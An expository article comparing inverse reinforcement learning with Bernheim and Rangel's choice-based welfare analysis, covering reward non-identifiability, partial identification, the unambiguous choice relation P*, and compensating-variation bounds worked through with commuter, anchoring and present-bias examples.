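# Set-valued reward inference and model-free welfare bounds

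## Inferring what is good for someone from what they do

Economists and computer scientists both try to infer what a person values from what the person does. Economists do this in welfare analysis, which asks whether a tax, regulation or other public measure leaves people better or worse off. In machine learning, the practice is called inverse reinforcement learning, and its usual purpose is to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down. Both fields look for a function that assigns numbers to outcomes, called a utility function in economics and a reward function in computer science.

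Each field also includes work that does not choose a single function. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank one option above another only where a person's choices do not contradict the ranking. Some work in inverse reinforcement learning computes and keeps every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

Inferring what people value from their behaviour is harder than recording the behaviour, but it is useful because a record is a poor guide to circumstances that have not yet arisen. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that nobody can tell from past sales alone what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car buyers want and used the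 estimate to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher one on petrol, could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

### Revealed preference

The economist's method starts with an inference Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. If a person takes x when y was available, the observer infers that the person ranks x above y, or at least no lower. In shopping data, the observer can tell what was available from prices, because the shopper could have bought any basket that cost no more than the one they chose.

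Inferring what is good for someone from their choices requires those choices to be consistent. The usual requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if a person chooses x when y is available, they never choose y and reject x when both are available. Suppose a coffee costs 2 and a tea costs 1, and a shopper spends 9 on four coffees and one tea. The shopper could have bought one coffee and four teas for 6. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends 9 on one coffee and four teas, although the earlier basket would now cost 6. The two choices imply opposite rankings of the same baskets, which violates the axiom.

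*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) restates the classic result that a person's choices from all subsets of a finite list of options satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference if and only if one ranking explains them all. The ranking is complete, meaning it compares any two options, and transitive, meaning that if a ranks above b and b above c, then a ranks above c. The person chooses from each set the options that no other option in the set beats.

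Schenone also shows that choices can fall short of this in two separate ways. A traveller might pick Amsterdam over Brussels, yet be willing to take either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. The traveller never picks something that a pairwise comparison rules out, but the comparisons do not form a ranking. A diner in an old example from Luce and Raiffa has the opposite problem. Offered chicken or steak tartare, the diner orders chicken, but switches to the steak when the menu also includes frog legs, because a kitchen that serves frog legs can probably be trusted with raw beef. The switch is sensible, but an observer who describes the options only as "chicken" and "steak" leaves out what the diner learned from the menu.

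Real choice data are also incomplete. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference*, point out that the weak axiom guarantees a transitive ranking only if the observer sees choices from all sets of up to three options, which no social scientist can expect to get from ordinary shopping. With fewer observations, the observer needs a stronger axiom that excludes longer cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z and z over x on three separate occasions. And someone who would accept either of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them, but an observer would see the same choice in both cases.

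Economists disagree about what a consistent ranking means. Many take choices as evidence of a person's true objectives. Bernheim and Rangel prefer to respect choices because they are choices, whether or not a coherent objective lies behind them. They therefore treat two conflicting choices as conflicting guidance, without assuming that one of them fails to reflect a true objective. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the more common view and assumes that there is a reward function to find.

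### Decisions that unfold over time

Many decisions come in sequences, where today's choice alters what is possible tomorrow. The standard model for these is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which specify how likely each next state is given the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

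A commuter wakes up either rested or tired, then either cycles to work or takes the bus. In this example, cycling always leaves the commuter tired the next morning and the bus always leaves them rested, though transitions may involve chance in general. The commuter starts rested, and γ is 0.5, so each day counts half as much as the day before. The table gives a reward for each state and action, and how often each pair occurs under the policy "cycle when rested, take the bus when tired".

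| State and action | Next morning | Reward | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, cycle | Tired | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| Rested, bus | Rested | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tired, cycle | Tired | 0 | 0 |
| Tired, bus | Rested | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The last column is the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over days t of γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a on day t).

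The commuter cycles on days 0, 2, 4 and so on, with weights 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which sum to 4/3. The bus days have weights 1/2, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 2/3. Multiplying both sums by 1 − γ, here one half, gives shares of 2/3 for cycling and 1/3 for the bus.

The value of a policy is the sum of each reward multiplied by its occupancy, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write as r·d in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For the commuter, who alternates between cycling and the bus, this gives 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8, the highest value any policy can reach. (The plain discounted total is this number divided by 1 − γ, or 1.6.) Always taking the bus gives 0.6, and always cycling gives 0.45, since the ride is pleasant only on the first day.

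The product form matters because it is linear in the reward. To claim that alternating is at least as good as always taking the bus is to claim that

2/3 × r(rested, cycle) + 1/3 × r(tired, bus) ≥ r(rested, bus).

An observer who doesn't know the rewards can still write down such inequalities, one for each policy the commuter could have followed but didn't.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and searches for a good policy, often by trial and error. This works very well in chess because the reward is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. The reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is less obvious. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to infer the reward function a person is maximising from their policy, or from a finite record of it.

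*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists typical uses. A health economist might study doctors' treatment decisions to learn how they trade benefit against risk, and an engineer might study expert drivers to train a car. In every case the log contains states and actions but not the reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

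Inferring reward from behaviour requires a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally. Since people in the same state often do different things, researchers commonly assume instead that people choose better actions with higher probability. Economists usually attribute the variation to temporary influences that the observer cannot see, while computer scientists often model a person who gains a little reward from randomness itself. Kang proves that, under the standard assumptions and with the scales matched, both accounts give exactly the same choice probabilities, so no amount of behavioural data could distinguish them.

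Even when the behaviour model is known, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an observer knows that the commuter acts optimally and sees them cycle when rested and take the bus when tired. The rewards in the table fit this behaviour. So does a reward of 0.5 for everything, which makes every policy optimal. A less trivial alternative gives 0.8 to cycling when rested, 0.8 to the bus when tired, 0.6 to the bus when rested and 0.1 to cycling when tired. The three policies are then worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, as before.

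The match comes from a general method that Rawat and Rust describe. Each state gets an arbitrary number h(s), which in the rival above is 0 for rested and −0.2 for tired. The method then adds γ times the expected h of the next state to each reward and subtracts the h of the current one. Over time these changes cancel, leaving only the h of the starting state, which is the same for all policies. So no amount of watching this commuter in this environment could distinguish the two rewards, though the best behaviour under each may differ if the transitions change.

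Many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed picking, from the rewards that fit, one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting the reward of every bus ride to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated reward can fit behaviour perfectly and still be false. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit to Stuart Russell in 1998.

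### Partial identification

Econometricians call this problem partial identification. An unknown quantity is partially identified when data and assumptions narrow its possible values but leave more than one.

The standard illustration is a survey with a missing answer. Five people rate their commute from 0 to 10. Four answer 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the fifth leaves the question blank. The four answers sum to 30, so the average for all five is between 30/5 = 6, if the missing answer is 0, and 40/5 = 8, if it is 10. The gap of 2 is one fifth of the scale because one fifth of the answers are missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the general rule and concludes that a bigger survey does not narrow the gap if the same share of answers is missing. With five thousand people and a thousand blanks, the gap would still be 2.

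Assuming that the people who skip the question resemble those who answer reduces the interval to a single average, 7.5. But Manski thinks that assumption is rarely credible outside ideal experiments, and some evidence supports him. *Partial Identification under MNAR Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a study of earnings surveys in which people at the bottom and the top of the distribution were the most likely not to answer. Manski argues more generally that stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, and that researchers should report the wide interval when that is all they can defend.

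Weaker assumptions can still narrow the bounds. In one of Manski's examples, data from three clinicians put a survival probability at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the probability is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in every interval, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval, 0.4 to 0.7, doesn't affect this result because the other two already imply it.

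*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) applies Manski's vocabulary to reward functions, which behaviour identifies only partially because different rewards can generate the same policy. The unknown is now a list of numbers, so the interval becomes a region in the space of such lists, which researchers call the feasible reward set.

### Acting on what the candidates share

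Many rewards would fit the same behaviour even if the commuter were perfectly rational. Actual people also choose inconsistently, or by mistake. A commuter may choose in the evening to cycle the next day, then choose the bus in the morning. Some would trust the evening choice because it is free of temptation, and others the morning choice because the commuter feels the effort of cycling only then. Bernheim and Rangel argue that we cannot tell from choices alone which side is right. They find similar conflicts where a choice depends on which option is the default, or on an arbitrary number that the person has just seen.

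The same facts undermine the behaviour model in inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, expect the standard models to be wrong in most situations, since all of them treat people as roughly optimal with some noise. They found that inferences based on strict optimality are highly sensitive to such errors, while inferences based on the model in which better actions are only more probable tolerate at least moderate errors. Some behaviour model is still needed, because behaviour does not restrict the reward at all without an assumed link between reward and action.

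A set of possible answers may still be enough to make a decision. Suppose the average commute rating is known only to lie between 6 and 8. Someone who will spend money on better bus lanes only if the average is below 5 can decide not to spend it, but they couldn't decide if their threshold were 7. Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* is similarly cautious about choices, ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

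The commuter example shows both outcomes for rewards. Every reward that fits the commuter's behaviour makes alternating at least as good as anything else. But suppose alternating becomes impossible, and a machine must book either a permanent bus pass or a permanent bicycle hire. Under the rewards in the table, the bus is better, 0.6 to 0.45. If we change two of those rewards, so that taking the bus when rested and cycling when tired are each worth 0.3, alternating is still the best policy, so the new rewards also fit the observed behaviour. But the bicycle is now better, 0.6 to 0.3. The question for both fields is how far one can rank options, or act, using only what all the candidate rewards share.

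## How choice-based welfare analysis ranks options

Bernheim and Rangel rank options using what a person would choose in each of many situations, without first looking for utility functions that might explain those choices. They write a choice situation as (X, d), where X is the set of options open to the person, given the information available to them, and d is the frame. (This d is not the occupancy measure.) A frame is a feature of the situation that may change the choice but that the evaluator does not count as part of the options. Examples include defaults, arbitrary numbers, the time at which the person decides, and the way someone presents the options.

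An option can be almost anything, such as a lunch, a lottery ticket, or a plan for spending over a lifetime. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under frame d. It contains several options if the person would accept any of them. The method works regardless of how the evaluator learns C. Economists usually observe some choices and predict the rest.

### Telling options from frames

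An evaluator can remove any inconsistency between choices by describing the options in more detail. The commuter's choices of the bicycle in the evening and the bus in the morning do not conflict if "the bus, chosen in the evening" and "the bus, chosen in the morning" are different options. But if an evaluator did this with every detail, each option would appear in only one situation, and no choice would be a guide to any other.

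Bernheim and Rangel propose to separate the features of an option from the features of a frame by imagining that a planner takes over the decision. If the planner must give someone either a red car or a green one, the planner can ask which the person would choose, because the colour means the same whoever chooses. Colour therefore belongs to the option. The time of choice, however, changes meaning when the planner takes over. "The bus, chosen by the commuter in the morning" becomes "the bus, chosen by the planner in the morning", and the commuter has never chosen between options of that kind. A planner who wants guidance from the commuter has to describe the options simply as the bus and the bicycle, treat the time of choice as a frame, and accept that the commuter's choices conflict.

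Hunger can be part of the option or part of the frame, depending on when the person feels it. Bernheim and Rangel count hunger at the time of eating as part of the option, so an option specifies what the person eats when hungry and what they eat when not. For hunger at the time of ordering, Bernheim (2016) gives the example of a man who orders lunch a week ahead, and whose order may depend on whether he places it at 1 pm, just after a meal, or at 4 pm, when he is hungry. A planner who orders for him can copy his choice of food but not his experience of ordering it, so the hour of the order is a frame.

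Other evaluators may draw the line elsewhere. The rest of the method works wherever they draw it, and two evaluators who reach different conclusions because they drew it differently can at least see why.

### The relations R′ and P*

The evaluator next decides which choices to use as guidance. The situations in which the person makes those choices form the welfare-relevant domain, G, which may include all the situations that the theory of behaviour covers or only some of them. Bernheim and Rangel assume that every non-empty finite set of options occurs in G with at least one frame, and that the person is willing to choose something in every situation in G. They do not assume that the choices are consistent.

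They then define two relations between options x and y:

- x R′ y holds if, in every situation in G where both are available, the person is willing to choose y only if they are also willing to choose x.
- x P* y holds if, in every situation in G where both are available, the person is not willing to choose y.

R′ generalises "at least as good as", and P*, the unambiguous choice relation, generalises "better than". The relation x P* y holds if the person never chooses y when x is available, even if they sometimes choose a third option instead of x. If frames don't affect choices and choices satisfy the usual axioms, R′ and P* are the ordinary relations of revealed preference. If choices depart only slightly from those of someone who maximises a continuous utility function, P* ranks options almost as that function does.

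Neither definition refers to the reasons for a choice, so the evaluator does not need a behaviour model to apply them. Bernheim gives an example in which two economists using such a model make the same predictions but disagree about what is good for people. Suppose each option has two scores, s and u, and people always choose the option with the highest s among those whose u passes some threshold. One economist takes u to measure how good an option is and s to measure how eye-catching it is, and concludes that people settle for whatever catches their eye among the options that are good enough. The other swaps the labels and concludes that people choose the best of the options they notice. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, still favour using a model when a policy maker faces inconsistent choices, but they acknowledge that this raises problems of its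 own.

### Why P* has no cycles

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never ranks options in a cycle, however erratic the choices are. A cyclic ranking would be useless for advice, because every option in the cycle is ranked below another.

Suppose P* had a cycle, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, …, x_N P* x₁. Consider the set of all N options. By the first assumption, this set occurs in G with some frame. Each option is ranked below another option in the set, so the person is not willing to choose any of them, which contradicts the second assumption.

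The proof needs the first assumption because the contradiction arises only when the person faces all N options together. If G contained only smaller sets, the person could choose something from each of them, and the ranking could still form a circle.

A similar argument covers chains that mix the two relations. Suppose x₁ P* x₂, x₂ R′ x₃, and so on, with the last option standing in the relation R′ to x₁. When all these options are available, the person will not choose x₂. They would choose x₃ only if they would also choose x₂, so they will not choose x₃ either. The same reasoning eliminates every other option, including x₁, which leaves nothing to choose, so no such cycle can exist. A planner who reads R′ as "no worse than" and P* as "better than" therefore cannot become a money pump, which is someone who can be led through a series of swaps, paying for at least one, and end up with the original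 option and less money.

This protection depends on P* being strict. A looser relation would rank x above y whenever x R′ y holds and y R′ x does not. Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a when offered two options at a time, but would accept any of the three when offered all of them. The looser relation ranks a above b, because the person sometimes accepts a and rejects b but never the reverse. For the same reason, it ranks b above c and c above a. P* ranks none of the three, because the person would accept any of them from the full set.

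### A worked example

P* has no cycles, but it may not be transitive. Bernheim and Rangel show this with an example that has three options and no frames. For each set, the table gives the person's choice and the options that P* does not rank below any other option in the set.

| Option set | Choice | Not improvable under P* |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a |
| {b, c} | b | b |
| {a, c} | c | a and c |
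| {a, b, c} | a | a |

Options a and b are both available in {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and the person chooses b from neither, so a P* b. Options b and c are both available in {b, c} and {a, b, c}, and the person chooses c from neither, so b P* c. But P* does not rank a and c, because the person chooses c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. P* is therefore not transitive, since transitivity would require a P* c.

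P* still gives clear advice about the full set. Since b is worse than a, and c is worse than b, only a remains.

If {a, b, c} is removed from G, the person's only choice between a and c is the one from {a, c}, where they choose c, so c P* a. Together with a P* b and b P* c, this makes a cycle. The first assumption no longer holds, because a finite set is missing from G. An evaluator who had to recommend one of the three options would find each worse than another. Each pair still has a best option, so the difficulty arises only for the set the evaluator knows nothing about. Once the evaluator observes or reliably predicts what the person would choose from all three, the cycle disappears.

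In the third row of the table, a counts as unimprovable in {a, c} although the person never chooses it there. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with a case loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers only one other flavour, but takes nothing when it offers thirty. Taking nothing may be best for the shopper, who chose it from the full range, or strawberry may be best, since the shopper chose it whenever the range was not overwhelming. The choices alone support both readings, and under P* neither option is an improvement on the other.

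### Never overruling a choice

If the person chooses x from the set X in some situation in G, then no option in X is better than x under P*. Bernheim and Rangel call this Observation 1. It follows from the definition of P*, because if y P* x held for some y in X, the person would never choose x when y was available, and here they did. An evaluator who relies on P* therefore cannot claim to improve on a choice within G by replacing it with another option from the same set. The evaluator can still find improvements to choices outside G, or where markets fail.

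A relation that ranked nothing would also never overrule a choice, but Theorem 2 shows that P* ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling one. Let Q be any strict relation (if it ranks x above y, it does not also rank y above x) under which nothing the person chooses within G is improvable. Then whenever Q ranks x above y, so does P*. To see why, suppose Q ranks x above y but P* does not. Then in some situation in G, the person chooses y although x is available. This makes y improvable under Q, which contradicts the condition on Q.

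Bernheim later derived P* another way, from three requirements on a welfare relation. The relation must have no cycles, must rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and must never imply that a choice within G could be improved. Only P* meets all three. The last two are enough to single it out, because the second makes the relation include every ranking in P* and the third prevents it from including any others.

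P* can rank two options even if the person would choose neither from the full set. In the worked example, someone facing all three options would choose a. If they are stuck with c and a planner can replace it with b, P* ranks the change as an improvement. A simpler rule, which calls an option best in a set if the person would choose it from that set under some frame, does not rank two options that the person would not choose.

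How much P* can rank depends on how often choices conflict. Bernheim imagines a woman who always takes an apple when there is one, and never takes an orange if she can have an apple, a pear or a banana. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the frame. Replacing her orange with any other fruit makes her better off, but replacing her pear with a banana has an ambiguous effect. When choices conflict, the amount of money that compensates a person for a change has an upper bound, CV-A, and a lower bound, CV-B. If the person maximises a separate utility function under each frame, and every option set occurs with every frame, P* ranks x above y exactly when all those functions do.

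### Removing suspect choices

An evaluator who finds that P* leaves too many pairs unranked can remove situations from G. P* ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y in a situation in G where x is available. Removing situations can eliminate such choices but can't add any, so P* keeps all its existing rankings and may gain more. For instance, P* ranks the bicycle above the bus if the evaluator drops the commuter's morning choice, and the bus above the bicycle if the evaluator drops the evening choice instead. Either ranking is justified only if the evaluator has a good reason for the removal.

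Bernheim and Rangel accept misperception of the options as a reason to ignore a choice. A person may notice only a few of the options, have a lapse of memory, forecast the consequences wrongly, or learn from experience more slowly than the information allows. Evidence of misperception has to come from outside the choices themselves. Suppose a person chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is written. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that the person is blind, the choice of x is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel make the same argument about addiction. They cite evidence that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain system that learns which rewards to expect from which cues. They would therefore ignore choices that an addicted person makes in the presence of those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance.

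Under Bernheim's later definition, a person makes a mistake when they misunderstand the options or their consequences and would choose something else from the same set without the misunderstanding. For example, a woman picks a yellow box because she remembers that it contains bananas, but it contains pears. Her choice is a mistake only if she would pick the red box of apples instead after looking inside. The definition avoids circularity because it does not refer to her true preferences. Otherwise, economists would identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and identify true preferences from choices that are not mistakes.

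The definition also gives the evaluator something to test. Suppose one asset pays $24 in 15 days, and another is a $10 investment that compounds at 6 per cent a day for 15 days. The investment ends at 10 × 1.06¹⁵ = $23.97, so the two are worth almost the same. Someone who will pay more for one than the other is responding to the description. That alone does not show which choice to ignore, because different descriptions might prompt different but equally well-informed judgements. But if the person also fails a test on compound interest, the evaluator has grounds to remove the choices about the growing investment and keep those about the $24 payment.

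Bernheim thinks that published work often falls short of this standard. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes sales tax than when the tax is added at the till. They in effect treated purchases made without the tax on the label as mistaken. But their exit survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten it while shopping, which would justify treating those purchases as mistaken. Or a label that includes the tax may make them think harder about what they give up to pay it. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

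Other grounds for removing choices are weaker. Following what the person usually chooses is unreliable because there are many ways to count situations, and the person may understand the options best in a rare frame. The problem with keeping only coherent choices is that any single choice is coherent on its own. Favoring simple choices between two options can also fail, because these choices can form a cycle, as the worked example shows. If a person makes the same mistake in every frame, removing choices cannot correct it.

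Where firm evidence is missing, Bernheim and Rangel suggest marking a situation as provisionally suspect and comparing the conclusions with and without it. This is much less ambitious than reconstructing a perfectly rational person. Sugden argues in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that most behavioural welfare economics implicitly assumes an "inner rational agent", an assumption with no basis in psychology. Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives this criticism on Bernheim's later interpretation, because the evaluator need not assume that a complete and consistent set of preferences exists in the person's mind. The method supports this reply because it allows conflicts to remain after the evaluator has removed every demonstrable mistake.

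### Choices between choices

Letting the commuter choose whether the evening choice or the morning choice should count would not resolve the conflict between them. The commuter would have to decide by the evening at the latest, when the cold ride is still hours away, and another choice made at a distance cannot settle whether people judge better at a distance or in the moment.

Bernheim and Rangel also object, more generally, that a choice between two choice situations is itself a choice situation. Its option set combines the options of both, and its frame describes the procedure, in which the person first picks a situation and then an option within it. Adding it to G may create new exceptions and cannot remove old ones, so P* ranks the same pairs as before or fewer. To rank more, the evaluator would also have to discard the choice made in the situation the person rejected, which means deciding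 in advance that choices between choices carry more authority. The evaluator could ask the person to choose at a higher level, but there is no natural place to stop, and the answers might cycle or reverse at every level.

### The case for following choices

Bernheim and Rangel's method rests on their view that choices deserve respect because they are choices, although Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, adds that choices may also be good proxies for well-being, or that deferring to them may lead to better government. The hardest case for this view comes from Kőszegi and Rabin, and Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) retell it in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. Norma has to divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally, because she would feel responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she wishes that someone else would take over and give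 her all of it. She would even refuse an offer to hand over the decision, since she would feel responsible for accepting. P* therefore ranks the equal split above taking everything, and a planner who follows it gives her the outcome she likes less. In 2016, Bernheim defended relying on choices by appealing to the judgement behind them. He doubts that people carry a finished ranking in their heads, and argues that they weigh their feelings and aims when they have to choose. They do so to select what is best for them, which is also the planner's purpose. People answering a happiness survey have a different purpose, so he gives their answers less authority. This is a good reason to prefer choices to surveys, but it does not resolve Norma's case, because her choice reflects her guilt about choosing. For such cases, Bernheim assumed that people care only about what they get, not about the act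 of choosing. Bernheim and colleagues later dropped that assumption and combined choices with reports of the feelings that people expect. In their online experiment, they estimated that participants were better off with a given division of money if a computer selected it than if they did so themselves. The difference was larger for unequal divisions, so an evaluator who relied on choices alone would overstate how much participants gained from a more equal one.

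## Welfare bounds in money when choices conflict

P* may show that a fare rise is bad for a commuter, but a planner who has to weigh the harm against the revenue also needs to know how bad it is. Economists usually measure this with the compensating variation, the smallest payment that makes up for a change. If the commuter would choose the new fare with a payment of 10 a week over the old fare, but would refuse it with a payment of 9, the compensating variation is between 9 and 10.

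If the commuter's choices depend on the frame, the same payment may be enough under one frame and too little under another. Bernheim and Rangel therefore define two amounts. Let x be anything the person is willing to choose in the old situation, and y anything they are willing to choose in the new one after receiving a payment. Then:

- CV-A is the lowest amount such that y P* x at every higher payment.
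- CV-B is the highest amount such that x P* y at every lower payment.

When the payment is above CV-A, the person never chooses what they had before if what they have now is available. When it is below CV-B, they never choose what they have now if what they had before is available. Between the two, their choices generally do not settle whether the payment is enough.

The word "every" is needed because the assumptions behind P* do not guarantee that more money is always better. A payment of 10 might be enough when 11 is not. CV-A is the level above which such reversals no longer occur. If the person would accept any of several options, the payment has to be enough for all of them.

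### A price rise with a shifting anchor

Suppose the commuter buys z bus rides a week and spends the remaining money, y, on other things. The commuter acts as if maximising

y + d·v(z),

where v(z) measures the appeal of the rides and d is an anchor, such as an arbitrary number on a poster, that makes rides seem more or less attractive. The anchor is a frame, and it can take any value from d_L to d_H. At a price p, the commuter buys rides until the next one is worth only its price, which happens when d·v′(z) = p. A higher d therefore shifts the whole demand curve upwards.

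Now the price rises from p₀ to p₁, and purchases fall from z₀ to z₁. Under an anchor d, the commuter prefers the new situation with a payment m if the payment covers any extra spending on rides plus the value of the rides given up:

m > p₁z₁ − p₀z₀ + d·[v(z₀) − v(z₁)].

Call the right-hand side m(d). It increases with d, since the lost rides matter more when rides seem more attractive. Every set of options can occur with every anchor here, so P* ranks the new situation higher only if the inequality holds for all values of d. The hardest case is d_H, so CV-A = m(d_H). By the same reasoning, CV-B = m(d_L). This is Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 5, which they write in terms of the demand curve:

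m(d) = (p₁ − p₀)·z₁ + the integral from z₁ to z₀ of [d·v′(z) − p₀] dz.

The first term is the extra cost of the rides the commuter still takes. The second is the value of the lost rides minus what they used to cost.

For example, let v′(z) = 10 − z, let d range from 0.8 to 1.2, and suppose the commuter makes both actual purchases at d = 1. When the price rises from 4 to 6, purchases fall from 6 rides to 4. Spending stays at 24, and v(6) − v(4) = 42 − 32 = 10, so m(d) = 10d.

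| Anchor used to evaluate the change | Extra cost of the 4 remaining rides | Net loss on the 2 rides given up | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 8 (CV-B) |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 4 | 12 (CV-A) |

An economist who ignored the anchor and used the observed demand curve would estimate a loss of 10. The bounds are 8 and 12, and they differ only because the commuter gave up two rides. If the commuter had kept buying six rides, the anchor would not have affected the loss, and both bounds would have been 12.

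Unlike ordinary compensating variations, these bounds do not add up over a sequence of changes. Suppose the price rises from 4 to 6 and then returns to 4. CV-A is 12 for the rise and −8 for the fall, for a total of 4, although the commuter ends up where they started and needs no compensation. Bernheim and Rangel do not consider this a serious problem, because a planner compensating someone for several changes should evaluate them together.

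### Changing only the frame

When only the frame changes, CV-A is always at least zero and CV-B is always at most zero. Suppose someone chooses x under the old frame and y under the new one, from the same set of options and with no payment. They chose each option when the other was available, so P* ranks neither above the other. A payment of zero is therefore neither clearly enough nor clearly too little.

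In the bus example, suppose the price stays at 4 but the anchor falls from 1 to 0.8. The commuter now buys five rides instead of six. The sixth ride is worth 4.5d and costs 4, so the loss from giving it up is 4.5d − 4. This is −0.4 under the low anchor (d = 0.8), which means the commuter gains by giving up the ride, and 1.4 under the high anchor (d = 1.2).

So an evaluator who counts choices under both frames can never show that a new label or a new anchor is, by itself, good or bad for someone. But if rejecting a default takes effort, changing the default also changes how much effort each option takes, and P* may be able to rank the results.

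### When the bounds close

The bounds in the bus example tighten as the anchor loses its influence. If d ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, the bounds are 9 and 11, and if it ranges from 0.99 to 1.01, they are 9.9 and 10.1. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 9 generalises this. If a sequence of choice patterns approaches those of someone who maximises a continuous utility function, then under mild conditions on the options and on the value of money, CV-A and CV-B both converge to that person's ordinary compensating variation.

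The proof considers two options whose utilities differ by some margin. Once all choices are close enough to the best available, the person never chooses the worse option when the better one is available, so P* ranks the pair correctly. A payment slightly above the ordinary compensating variation makes the new situation better by some margin, and one slightly below makes it worse by some margin. As the anomalies shrink, P* eventually ranks both cases, so CV-A and CV-B converge.

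This result justifies the common practice of ignoring small anomalies. But the choices must be close to the best in every situation in the welfare-relevant domain. If one poster in the bus example raised d to 2, CV-A would be 20, no matter how rarely the commuter saw it.

### Present bias over short and long horizons

A small bias can also produce wide bounds if it affects a long series of decisions. In a standard model of present bias, a person who chooses at time 1 among plans for consumption c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on maximises

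U₁ = u(c₁) + β·[δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …].

The factor δ represents ordinary discounting. The factor β, also below 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. At time 2 the person applies β afresh to everything after time 2, so they may abandon their earlier plan. The frame is the decision tree, which specifies what the person can decide at each date and when they can commit.

Theorem 4 covers an evaluator who counts choices in every possible tree. With u(0) set to zero, P* ranks a plan C′ above a plan C″ exactly when W₁(C′) > U₁(C″), where

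W₁ = u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + ….

In W₁, β applies again with each further period, so C′ has to beat C″ even after a much heavier discount.

A small example shows where the repeated discount comes from. Let β be 0.95, ignore δ, and measure utility in money. Someone can receive either 104 or 100 in two days. They would take the 104 if offered a direct choice. But suppose they must decide today whether to lock in the 100. If they don't, then tomorrow they can take 99 at once or wait one more day for the 104. Tomorrow the 104 will be worth 0.95 × 104 = 98.8 to them, so they will take the 99. They foresee this today, and because 99 tomorrow is now worth 94.05 to them and 100 in two days is worth 95, they lock in the 100. Because they chose it with 104 available, P* does not rank 104 above 100.

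The bounds follow from the theorem. Suppose someone loses a payment of 100 due in k days and receives a different payment that day instead. Because the dates match, δ cancels, and CV-A is 100/βᵏ⁻¹ and CV-B is 100 × βᵏ⁻¹.

| Days until payment | CV-B | CV-A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 105.26 |
| 7 | 73.51 | 136.04 |
| 30 | 22.59 | 442.60 |
| 365 | less than 0.000001 | about 12.8 billion |

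The sensible answer in every row is 100. The bounds are informative when the payment is a week away but useless when it is a year away. Bernheim and Rangel warn that, with daily periods and a β of 0.95, the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement. The bounds also depend on how long "the present" lasts. If each period were a year instead of a day, the bounds for a payment 30 years away would be those in the 30-day row.

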